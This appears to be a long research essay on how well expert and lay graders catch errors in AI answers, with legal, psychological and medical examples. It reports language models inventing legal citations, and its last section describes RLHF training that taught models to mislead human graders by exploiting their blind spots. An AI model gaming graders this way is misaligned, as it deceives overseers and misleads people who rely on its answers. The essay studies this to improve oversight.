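Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), ran such a test with 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone ruled on two imaginary cases. In the first, the defendants had left 400 large water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the United States illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it while building a border fence.

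In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre and claimed not to know that this was illegal. The researchers varied whether the centre provided information about abortion or counselled women on alternatives to it. In both cases, they judged that the detail they varied was irrelevant to what the statute meant.

The public's verdicts depended heavily on whether people sympathised with the defendants. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and shared responsibility, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers.

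The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it went against them, averaged over both cases.

| Group | Effect of values (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 | −17 to 7 |

The judges and lawyers resisted the cue better than the public, although the lawyers' results are also consistent with a moderate bias. The students' results are consistent with anything from no bias to as much bias as the public showed. Clear majorities of the judges and lawyers also agreed on how to read each statute, while the public was mostly split. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's name for an ability to recognise types of cases and focus on the features that matter.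 Lawyers acquire it through training and practice.

The protection did not extend beyond legal questions. When the researchers asked about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided along much the same lines as the public. A lawyer who reads statutes neutrally may therefore still grade an answer about climate policy according to their own values.

This is good evidence that professional training can protect people from a cue, but it doesn't show that the judges' verdicts were correct. Both statutes were ambiguous, so there was no correct answer to check the verdicts against. Lawyers also learn to ignore a defendant's politics but to rely on citations. Recognising a familiar type of case might not help them spot a wrong answer that looks like competent legal work.

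### What lay people make of AI legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how people without legal training respond to such answers. They collected 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, and had ChatGPT-4o and specialist lawyers answer them. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

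Fifty participants who didn't know who had written the answers gave ChatGPT's an average score of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat, 78 new participants also scored ChatGPT's answers higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. The scores didn't differ significantly among 50 people who were told the source of each answer. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did only a little better than chance (AUC 0.59).

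ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read on a readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have confused complexity with quality. They did not check whether the advice was accurate, so it is unclear whether the preference for ChatGPT was a mistake.

One pair of answers, from ChatGPT and a lawyer, suggests that a lawyer might notice a citation to a law that doesn't exist. The questioner's father had received a ticket for breaking section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law", but no UK statute has that name. ChatGPT repeated the name and explained that the section made it an offence to cause an unnecessary obstruction, which looks like research to someone who doesn't know the statutes. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns traffic orders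 for particular roads, and explained that law instead.

A traffic lawyer grading the two answers would probably catch this, but no lawyers rated the advice. Neither experiment directly compares experts and novices as graders of AI legal answers. Court cases about false citations can't show how the two groups differ either, because they have no comparison group.

### Invented cases in proper form

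A legal citation has a strict form. For example, 322 Neb. 892 means volume 322 of the Nebraska Reports, page 892. A lawyer normally takes such a reference to mean that the decision exists and that a colleague has read it, while many other people see only numbers and abbreviations. But a language model can write a perfectly formed citation for a case that doesn't exist. The form may reassure lawyers more than lay people, much as a famous author's name on a visual argument swayed mathematicians but not students.

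Legal knowledge could also expose some fake citations. A lawyer might know without looking anything up that a 2026 decision can't appear in F.3d, a series of federal appeals decisions that ended in 2021. Whether lawyers are more or less vulnerable to invented citations than other people presumably depends on how often those citations contain such errors.

Such citations became notorious in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about material that AI invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November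 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). We can't conclude from these counts that legal training makes people less likely to fall for a false citation, because we don't know how many filings each group wrote with AI or how many false citations each group caught before filing. The database also doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It can't include false citations that nobody noticed.

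### Failing to check and failing to recognise

A lawyer can file an invented citation for two quite different reasons. They may never have checked it, or they may have considered it carefully and thought it was real. Suppose a person looks up a share C of the invented citations they meet, and looking one up always exposes it. Of those they don't look up, they recognise a share R as false. The share that gets through is:

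M = (1 − C)(1 − R)

A lawyer who looks up 10% of false citations and recognises half of the rest would let 45% through, as would a lay person who looks up half and recognises 10% of the rest. The lawyer is much better at recognising false citations but relies on that ability too often. Court records would show the same result for both. Requiring both to look up every citation would solve the problem, whereas more legal training would mainly help the lay person.

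The Nebraska case *State v. Smith*, cited above, seems to involve a failure to check. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a lawyer's brief cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. We therefore can't conclude from this case that a well-formed citation from an AI persuaded the lawyer.

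Senior lawyers don't always check their citations either. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

People don't always check thoroughly, even after learning about a mistake. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief after fake cases were found in the original, and that the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

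A similar correction in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, involved real decisions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), a lawyer learned that quotations in a brief were false and removed the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

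Looking up the citations in the Delaware brief would have shown only that the decisions existed. Someone had to read them to find out that the brief misrepresented them. Hicks lists what catches each kind of legal mistake:

- A free look-up tool can catch an invented case.
- Careful reading can catch a real case that doesn't support the point.
- A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can catch a case that is no longer good law.
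- A lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a weak argument, such as an unnecessary concession.

Invented cases have received the most publicity, but catching them takes the least expertise. A grading project could give that check to a clerk or a program and save the lawyers' time for the reading and the arguments. Lawyers may be especially needed for the arguments, since Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

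Graders shouldn't assume that a citation is reliable just because it came from a specialist product. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those rates may not apply to current tools, but lawyers may still skip checking a citation because they recognize the database's name.

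### Scholars reading about their own papers

The court cases rarely show whether a lawyer could have recognised a false citation. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* provides better evidence, because its ten scientists and engineers, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience, judged answers about papers they had written themselves. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their papers, and a language model answered them with citations. The experts talked through the answers on first reading, then went through them again with a list of questions about possible errors.

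On the first reading, all ten experts noticed that the model had misinterpreted something in their work, and eight noticed wrong details. Only one noticed fabricated citation information, apparently by chance, because the errors were in the expert's own name. With the list of questions, eight experts found fabricated citation information according to the paper's table, though its text mentions only five.

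Lack of knowledge can't explain all of these misses. Few people remember the DOI (the long identifying code) of an article they wrote, but most know its title and co-authors. The experts were probably paying attention to the scientific claims and not to the references. In the formula's terms, they could have recognised many of the false details if they had looked at them.

The second reading may have helped simply because it was a second reading. However, the experts found no more invented terms or figures that time, which suggests that the specific questions about citations made the difference, although there may have been few other inventions left to find. The researchers had not planted the errors, so nobody knows what share of the false citations the experts missed.

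People may also read citations to their own papers less carefully than other citations, because they already know the source. A scholar grading an answer about somebody else's work has more reason to read the citation closely, but is less likely to notice a wrong co-author without looking it up. The experiment had no novices, so it can't show whether scholars trust a well-formed reference more than other readers do.

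In their evaluation, Oliveira and colleagues found that verification was a persistent burden, and that superficially plausible citations, fluent language and coherent structure helped to hide errors. Because these features occurred together, the finding doesn't show how much the citations alone contributed.

While developing its list of errors, *An Expert Schema* also compared two scientists with a language-model developer who lacked their expertise. The scientists commented on 68 answers about their papers, and then all three people labelled the problems. Of the 49 different labels they produced, 20 were shared by the scientists and the developer, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer. For one answer about testing a set of microphones, the scientist identified an error in the order of events, while the developer recorded only that the answer lacked detail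 and crucial information.

This suggests that experts describe errors more precisely, and that a developer notices some things the experts miss. But the developer was labelling the scientists' written comments, which already pointed out the problems. To find out which errors the developer would have missed, the researchers would have needed to show the developer the answers without the comments.

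## Finding the errors that experts are badly placed to catch

The developer in that comparison recorded some problems that the scientists did not, even though the answers were about the scientists' own papers. Experts may miss some errors because everyone does. They may also miss certain errors more often than novices do, and familiar terminology may be the reason. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly. Psychologists have studied several ways that knowledge might fail to prevent an error, or even help cause one.

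### Knowing the fact and missing the error

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the "Moses illusion", and they use the term "knowledge neglect" for the underlying failure to use what one knows. According to a psychologist's article in The Conversation, 80% of participants in the original study missed the error, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions would be flawed. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a later study in which Duke undergraduates missed the error in 41% of similar questions, although they knew the right answers.

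The usual explanation is that readers accept a partial match between the question and what they remember. Moses and Noah are both figures from the early books of the Bible, so the question seems close enough. Hardly anyone is fooled when the question names Nixon instead. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) likewise links the illusion to how closely the wrong word is related in meaning to the right one. *Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020), a review of how people decide what is true, points out that ordinary speech is full of slips, so people get used to letting small mismatches pass.

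An answer about drugs can contain the same kind of error. Idarucizumab is an antidote that reverses dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. It does not reverse apixaban, another clot-preventing drug that doctors prescribe to many of the same patients. A doctor might therefore miss the error in "idarucizumab reverses apixaban", though they would never miss the one in "idarucizumab reverses penicillin".

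*Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested whether specialists are immune to the illusion in their own field, where they have met the facts many times. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields, so each group served as novices in the other's field. The students watched for errors as they answered, and some of the questions had false premises. One question was in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold.

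The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. Biology students were less likely than history students to answer a question in which helium replaced hydrogen as a component of water. But expertise did not remove the illusion, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors, so the students probably weren't just skipping over the wrong word. Some may have noticed an error and answered the question they thought the researchers meant, although the instruction to watch for errors should have discouraged this.

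A more serious objection is that people answering a question are distracted from its premise, whereas graders are supposed to check every claim. Checking helps, but less than one might hope. The article in The Conversation reports an experiment in which people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, though their knowledge should have let them catch at least 70%.

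Those readers were not specialists. The study closest to grading by experts involved members of a car enthusiasts' forum. According to *Reading Less and Learning More*, Lucassen and Schraagen found that people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia. Like the result for the graduate students, this is evidence that expertise protects readers, though incompletely.

### When the words are easy to read

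People also tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question and others in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. People noticed more of the errors in the hard-to-read font, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question with no error. The font may have made them more suspicious of every question, more than it improved their ability to tell flawed questions from sound ones.

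Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and knowing the facts does not always protect people from its effect. In experiments that Brashier and Marsh review, false statements seemed truer to people who had seen them before, even when the statements contradicted facts those people knew. Just seeing a topic mentioned, such as the body temperature of a hen, made detailed claims about it more believable later.

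This suggests one way expertise could cause errors. A pharmacist has read about macrolides and liver enzymes hundreds of times, so a new claim about them may be easy to process even if it is false. A novice finds the same words harder to read and may become suspicious. However, the participants in these experiments were ordinary readers, and the researchers varied fonts and repetition, not technical vocabulary.

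### Remembering what was never there

Knowledge can also add things to memory. In *The Dark Side of Expertise* (Castel, McCabe and colleagues, 2007), 40 undergraduates studied 11 animal names that are also the names of American football teams, such as "dolphins", "broncos" and "bears". They saw each name for one second, did an unrelated task for ten minutes, and then wrote down the names they remembered. They did the same with a list of body parts. They then took a 30-question football quiz, which was used to divide them into 20 with high knowledge and 20 with low knowledge.

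The high-knowledge group, who were football fans, recalled more of the animal names on the list, but they also falsely recalled more of the three team names that were not on it ("eagles", "panthers" and "cardinals"). Calculated from the published statistics, the differences were about 1.5 standard deviations in correct recall and 0.8 in false recall. The groups did not differ in either measure for body parts, so the fans' false recalls were not simply due to worse memory or a habit of guessing.

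Castel and colleagues suggest that knowledge of football organised the names in memory, which helped the fans recall them but also brought to mind teams they had not seen. They cite similar results from other fields. Business students falsely recalled more business terms than other students did, and baseball experts more often "recognised" baseball items they had not been shown.

The football "experts" were students who got at least 18 of the 30 questions right, so the study provides little evidence about professionals. *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* (Johnson, Simpson and Brady, 2025) is a more direct reply, a conference poster about fans of American football and ice hockey. The fans looked at team logos and later judged which ones they had seen in the experiment. As in the earlier work, they made more false alarms for logos from their own sport, but they also correctly recognized more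 of that sport's logos. A ROC analysis found that they distinguished seen from unseen logos equally well in both sports, but were readier to say they had seen logos from their own. The fans could not tell whether a logo was familiar from the experiment or from years of watching the sport.

In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues used photographs of games that the fans had not seen before. This time, the fans recognised photographs from their own sport better than those from the other sport. Knowledge therefore seems to help with new material and to cause false alarms when the material is very familiar. This evidence is not conclusive, because recognising logos is a different task from recalling names.

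These results apply only in part to graders, who normally have the answer on the screen and do not need to remember it. They may apply best to omissions. Suppose an answer about a blood thinner does not say to check the patient's kidney function. A specialist who always checks it may later believe that the answer said to, particularly when filling in a rubric after reading several long answers. A novice without that habit has less reason to make this mistake. No experiment described here tests this, but a developer could reduce the risk by requiring graders to highlight the sentence that meets each criterion.

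### Looking for the usual problem

An expert may also decide too quickly what kind of problem they have. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports three experiments using the remote associates task, in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. Under some conditions, people who knew a lot about a field did worse because their knowledge kept them searching in the wrong place.

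Suppose the three words are "capsule", "zone" and "bomb". The answer is "time", but a pharmacist who sees "capsule" might keep thinking of medicines. A pharmacist grading an answer about two drugs might likewise recognise a question about interactions, confirm that the interaction is described correctly, and miss that the dose is ten times too high. A novice checking each sentence in turn could catch the error by looking up the dose. But finding a missing word is a creative task, and someone checking a given answer has much less room to search in the wrong direction.

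### Being sure of a wrong answer

These failures would matter little if experts felt unsure whenever they were wrong, because they could look things up. Han and Dunning asked experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment to answer questions from the field and rate their confidence in each answer. In one question, described in Dinerstein's (2024) commentary *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, participants judged whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It does not, because p-values are calculated assuming that the null hypothesis is true, but the statement sounds like something from a statistics course.

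The experts were less overconfident overall than the non-experts and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident in their wrong ones. These findings are compatible. Suppose an expert gets 85 of 100 questions right with 90% confidence and 15 wrong with 80% confidence. The expert's average confidence is 88.5%, only 3.5 points above their accuracy. A novice who gets 60 right with 75% confidence and 40 wrong with 70% confidence averages 73%, which is 13 points above their accuracy, even though the novice is less confident than the expert when wrong. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, similarly explains that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right and were justifiably confident in those.

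This may be a statistical effect rather than a blind spot. Experts answer most ordinary questions correctly, so the questions they still get wrong are a different and harder set. The table shows invented results for 80 ordinary questions and 20 traps, which are questions with a wrong answer that appeals to everyone.

| Questions | Wrong answers by novices | Wrong answers by experts | Confidence when wrong, both groups |
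|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary | 40 | 5 | 60% |
| 20 traps | 15 | 10 | 80% |

In this example, experts and novices are equally confident when wrong on the same kind of question. The experts' wrong answers average 73% confidence and the novices' 65% because people are more confident in their mistakes on traps, which account for two-thirds of the experts' mistakes and about a quarter of the novices'. The experts are no worse at noticing their own errors, and they fall for fewer traps than the novices do.

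Han and Dunning adjusted for question difficulty in one analysis. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and most questions in a field are easier for its experts. Dinerstein reports that after the adjustment, experts were no longer better calibrated and were more overconfident than non-experts. This weakens the objection as an explanation of the whole pattern. But the analysis measured overconfidence across all answers, so it doesn't directly show how confident the two groups were when wrong. A better test would compare experts and non-experts who gave the same wrong answer to the same question.

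Difficulty also affects a statistic called Murphy's resolution, which measures how well people's confidence sorts their right answers from their wrong ones:

R = (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)²

N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number given at confidence level k, aₖ is the share of those that are right, and a is the share right overall. R, the resolution, is 0 if people are right equally often at every confidence level. Resolution was low for both experts and non-experts. But R can't be larger than a(1 − a), which is 0.24 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for someone who is right 90% of the time. So if experts and non-experts have the same R, the experts may be closer to their maximum.

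Despite these objections, the practical warning is sound. A developer who gets second opinions only on low-confidence grades will miss many of the experts' mistakes, whether expertise or hard questions caused them.

### The edge of competence

Experts are probably most at risk of missing errors at the edge of their competence, where questions feel familiar but lie just outside what they know well, as when a cardiologist grades an answer about kidney drugs.

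A variant of the formula for invented citations shows why the edge might be worse than both the speciality itself and a completely foreign subject. Let K be the share of errors that a grader knows enough to catch, and S the share of the remaining errors on which the grader feels too sure to look anything up. If looking something up always exposes the error, the share that gets through is:

L = (1 − K)S

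Suppose the cardiologist has a K of 90% and an S of 95% for heart drugs, 50% and 80% for kidney drugs, and 10% and 20% for skin conditions. Then about 10% of the errors about heart drugs get through, 40% of those about kidney drugs, and 18% of those about skin conditions. The cardiologist knows least about skin conditions but is aware of this and looks things up, so a smaller share of those errors gets through than of errors about kidney drugs.

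These figures are invented, and the result depends on confidence falling more slowly than knowledge as the subject gets further from the grader's expertise. The training experiment in which people felt surer about GPS material they had not studied suggests this can happen. If graders can't look things up and don't reject answers they are unsure about, the peak at the edge may disappear, because their doubt then can't lead them to a correct grade.

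*Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* (Hansson, Buratti and Allwood, 2017) found that experts reported less ignorance of their own discipline than students did. The participants were 380 academics with doctorates and 401 students in history, medicine, physics and psychology. They estimated how much of everything there is to know in parts of their discipline they knew or did not know. The experts were probably right to report less ignorance, since they did know more, though the study did not check the estimates. But the result does not support the common saying that the more people learn, the more they realise they don't know, so it gives no reason to expect that experts will automatically recognise the edge of their competence and slow down.

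### Which claims the evidence supports

There is good evidence that experts miss some errors. Biology and history students missed false premises in their own fields, and radiologists misdiagnosed half of the X-rays that came with wrong advice.

Much less evidence supports the claim that experts miss some errors more often than novices do. In the football study, people who knew more made more mistakes, but these were mistakes of memory, and Johnson and colleagues explain a similar result as a shift in threshold. Han and Dunning found that experts were confident in their wrong answers, not that they gave more of them. When people looked for errors in text, those with more knowledge did better on average. They could still have done worse on some type of error, but the published summaries of those studies do not separate the errors by type.

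Showing that familiar terminology causes the misses requires an experiment that changes the terminology but keeps the error the same. The font experiment shows that ease of reading can affect whether people notice an error, and the comparison of Moses and Nixon shows that a wrong word is harder to catch when it is closely related to the right one. Neither compared experts with novices. The logos and photographs did vary familiarity among people who knew a sport, but they also differ in many other ways, and the fans were judging what they had seen rather than what was true.

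Experts who grade AI answers could therefore plausibly have blind spots that other graders don't, but this has not been established. A developer with a few dozen graders could look for them directly.

### A procedure for locating blind spots

The procedure proposed below is based on the designs of these experiments. It uses cardiologists as the experts and newly qualified doctors as the novices.

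1. Choose subjects at graded distances from the speciality, such as heart drugs, kidney drugs and skin conditions. A short test can confirm the distances. At the edge, cardiologists should still say they know most of the terms but should answer fewer questions correctly than they do about heart drugs.
2. Write correct answers on each subject and make a wrong version of each by planting one error. A specialist in that subject should check both versions. If kidney specialists can't find an error about kidney drugs, it is too obscure to reveal anything about cardiologists.
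3. Write each version once in technical terms and once in plain words. "Apixaban is a direct oral anticoagulant, and idarucizumab reverses it" becomes "Apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots, and idarucizumab reverses it." The error and the drug names stay the same. The two wordings should also be about equally long.
4. Show each grader only one of the four versions of any answer. With 20 answers per subject, five in each version, a grader judges 60 answers.
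5. Ask for a verdict, a confidence rating and, for rejections, the sentence that is wrong. Graders should not look anything up in this round.
6. Afterwards, ask about the facts directly, for example which drug idarucizumab reverses. Researchers use the same check in studies of the Moses illusion. It separates graders who did not know the fact from those who knew it and failed to use it.
7. Compare how often experts and novices accept the wrong answers in each combination of subject and wording, and do the same for the right answers.

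*Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found, as the tests with blood cells did, that people were better at catching errors when errors were more common. Half of the answers in this test are wrong, so it may show which kinds of errors experts miss but underestimate how often they miss them in ordinary work.

The next table shows invented false acceptance rates. Assume that both groups accept 80% of the right answers in every row.

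| Subject and wording | Novices | Cardiologists, if protection holds | Cardiologists, if substitution holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs, plain | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Heart drugs, technical | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| Kidney drugs, plain | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Kidney drugs, technical | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Skin conditions, plain | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Skin conditions, technical | 50% | 50% | 55% |

Under protection, the cardiologists miss more errors as the questions get further from the heart, but they never do worse than the novices, and the wording makes no difference to them. Under substitution, technical wording raises the share of wrong answers about kidney drugs that the cardiologists accept from 35% to 70%, while the novices' share falls slightly and is now the lower of the two. Across all six rows, though, the cardiologists still accept fewer wrong answers on average, 42% against 51%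 for the novices.

The remedy depends on whether technical wording also makes the cardiologists accept more right answers about kidney drugs. If it raised their acceptance of right answers from 80% to 96%, their d′ would be unchanged. Asking them to be stricter could then remove the extra errors, though they would also reject more right answers. If acceptance of right answers stayed at 80%, strictness alone would not restore their lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

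Answers to the questions at the end suggest other remedies. Cardiologists who did not know the fact need a reference source or a kidney specialist, while those who knew it may need to read differently. In the story experiments, judging each sentence separately helped people detect errors, but slowing the stories down or printing the critical information in red made them more likely to repeat the errors later.

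A blind spot would be more dangerous if graders were highly confident in their wrong verdicts, because they would be unlikely to look anything up in ordinary work. To check this, the analyst should compare confidence between people who accepted the same wrong answer, which avoids part of the objection to Han and Dunning's result.

With six combinations to examine, one may look bad by chance. Suppose a grader has a 30% chance of accepting any wrong answer and judges ten wrong answers in each combination. There is about a 25% chance that the grader will accept six or more in at least one combination. A developer should therefore pool the results of many graders, then retest any combination that looks like a blind spot, using new answers.

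## Testing what happens when a model is trained against expert graders

The procedure for finding blind spots gives graders a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the grades. If cardiologists accept a certain kind of wrong answer about kidney drugs, training a model on their grades rewards that kind of answer, and the model may produce more of it. Optimization against a grader means training a model, or selecting its outputs, to win that grader's approval. It could cause a blind spot that hardly affects an evaluation to produce a common fault in the model's answers.

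### Approval rose but correctness did not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided the first direct evidence that such training can make graders less accurate. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. People then graded outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

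The 35 graders for the reading task came from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 graders for the programming task were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and all were experienced in Python. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and kept those who did acceptably in a trial round. Graders had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

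| Task and source of the training reward | Grading errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely rose. After training, graders in the first row were wrong more than half the time. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

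Training used automated scoring instead of human graders. For the reading task, a reward model predicted human judgements. For programming, the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the graders' own tests too. One passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the grader's first test.

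The trained model's programs were also harder to read, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that graders tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In the reading task, the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. This suggests that training removed only the errors people catch. But the evidence comes from examples, graders' comments and two measures of program complexity. Wen and colleagues did not count the errors of each type.

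The researchers also trained the models with a more accurate reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. The programmers became more confident and better calibrated. The readers often chose "unsure", because this reward did not encourage convincing explanations. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding answers that look right, not from training in general.

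Wen and colleagues did not compare experts with novices, and they name this as a limitation. The programming graders knew the language well, so some competence is not enough to prevent the effect. A professional developer with more time might or might not have prevented it, depending on which errors they would still have accepted.

### A toy model of selection

A calculation shows why the type of error matters. Suppose a model's answers are right half the time, and expert graders pass 85% of the right ones. Of the wrong answers, 80% contain plain errors and pass 10% of the time. Another 15% contain errors at the edge of the experts' competence and pass 40% of the time. The last 5% contain errors in the experts' blind spot and pass 95% of the time. A blind-spot error can pass more often than a right answer because it is what the expert expects to read, while right answers are sometimes clumsy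 or surprising.

Each round of selection multiplies the share of every type by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. If type i starts with share sᵢ and has pass rate pᵢ, its share after n rounds is:

shareᵢ(n) = sᵢpᵢⁿ ÷ Σ sⱼpⱼⁿ

A round stands for a certain amount of selection, not one step of a real training run. The table's last column shows the percentage of answers the experts would pass at that point.

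| Rounds | Right | Plain errors | Edge-of-competence errors | Blind-spot errors | All wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 50.0% | 52% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 18.1% | 77% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 86% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 86% |
| 20 | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 88% |

At first, training reduces the share of wrong answers, which reaches a low of 7.9% after four rounds. The share then climbs, and by round 27 blind-spot errors outnumber right answers. Approval rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only approval would see no reason to stop.

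To see why this happens, divide the share of an error type by the share of right answers. The sum cancels, which leaves:

(sᵢ ÷ s_right) × (pᵢ ÷ p_right)ⁿ

The second fraction is 0.12 for plain errors and 0.47 for edge-of-competence errors, so its powers shrink towards zero. For blind-spot errors it is 1.12, so its powers grow without limit. In this model, sustained selection therefore favours wrong answers only if some error type passes more often than right answers do. How common that type is at the start affects only how long it takes to spread. An error type that passes exactly as often as right answers keeps the same ratio to them.

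An ordinary test of these experts would not reveal the danger. They accept 85% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. A hypothetical group of novices also accepts 85% of right answers, but passes 30% of the plain errors, 50% of the edge-of-competence errors and 60% of the blind-spot errors. These novices accept 34.5% of wrong answers overall, and their d′ is only 1.4. After one round, 29% of the answers they select are wrong, compared with 18% for the experts. After 20 rounds, almost none of the novices' selected answers are wrong, but 32% of the experts' are. I have no evidence that real groups differ this way, but the example shows that graders who do better in an evaluation can still be a worse choice for long training.

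In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use biologists' equations for natural selection to describe training. The equations predict that wrong answers die out if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and spread if the reverse is true. When the researchers flipped the verdicts of programming tests at random, training helped or harmed the model as predicted. For the invented experts, the difference between the two acceptance rates falls from 66 points (85% − 19%) to −5 points after four rounds, and the share of wrong answers starts to rise. By then most of the remaining errors are in the blind spot, and the experts accept 90% of the wrong answers. The rule still works if someone keeps measuring the rates, which Rad and colleagues note can drift during training.

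Random grading mistakes are much less dangerous than consistent ones, because a model can't learn to trigger them. In a programming experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the rates of random false acceptances and false rejections both rose from 5% to 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. By that reasoning, a tired pharmacist who makes random mistakes would do less damage than an alert one who consistently misses the same kind of error. However, nearly all the survey's evidence concerns programs and model judges rather than human graders, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

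### What the toy model leaves out

The condition assumes that training can simply make right answers more common. On hard questions, training can only encourage honest attempts, and some of those fail. Suppose honest attempts are right 60% of the time and contain plain errors the rest of the time. If graders accept 85% of right answers and 10% of plainly wrong ones, honest attempts pass 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10%, or 55% of the time. A confident, technical style that gets 70% of wrong answers accepted would pass more often, even though 70% is less than 85%. The toy condition is therefore too reassuring on hard questions, where the comparison that matters is between ways of answering.

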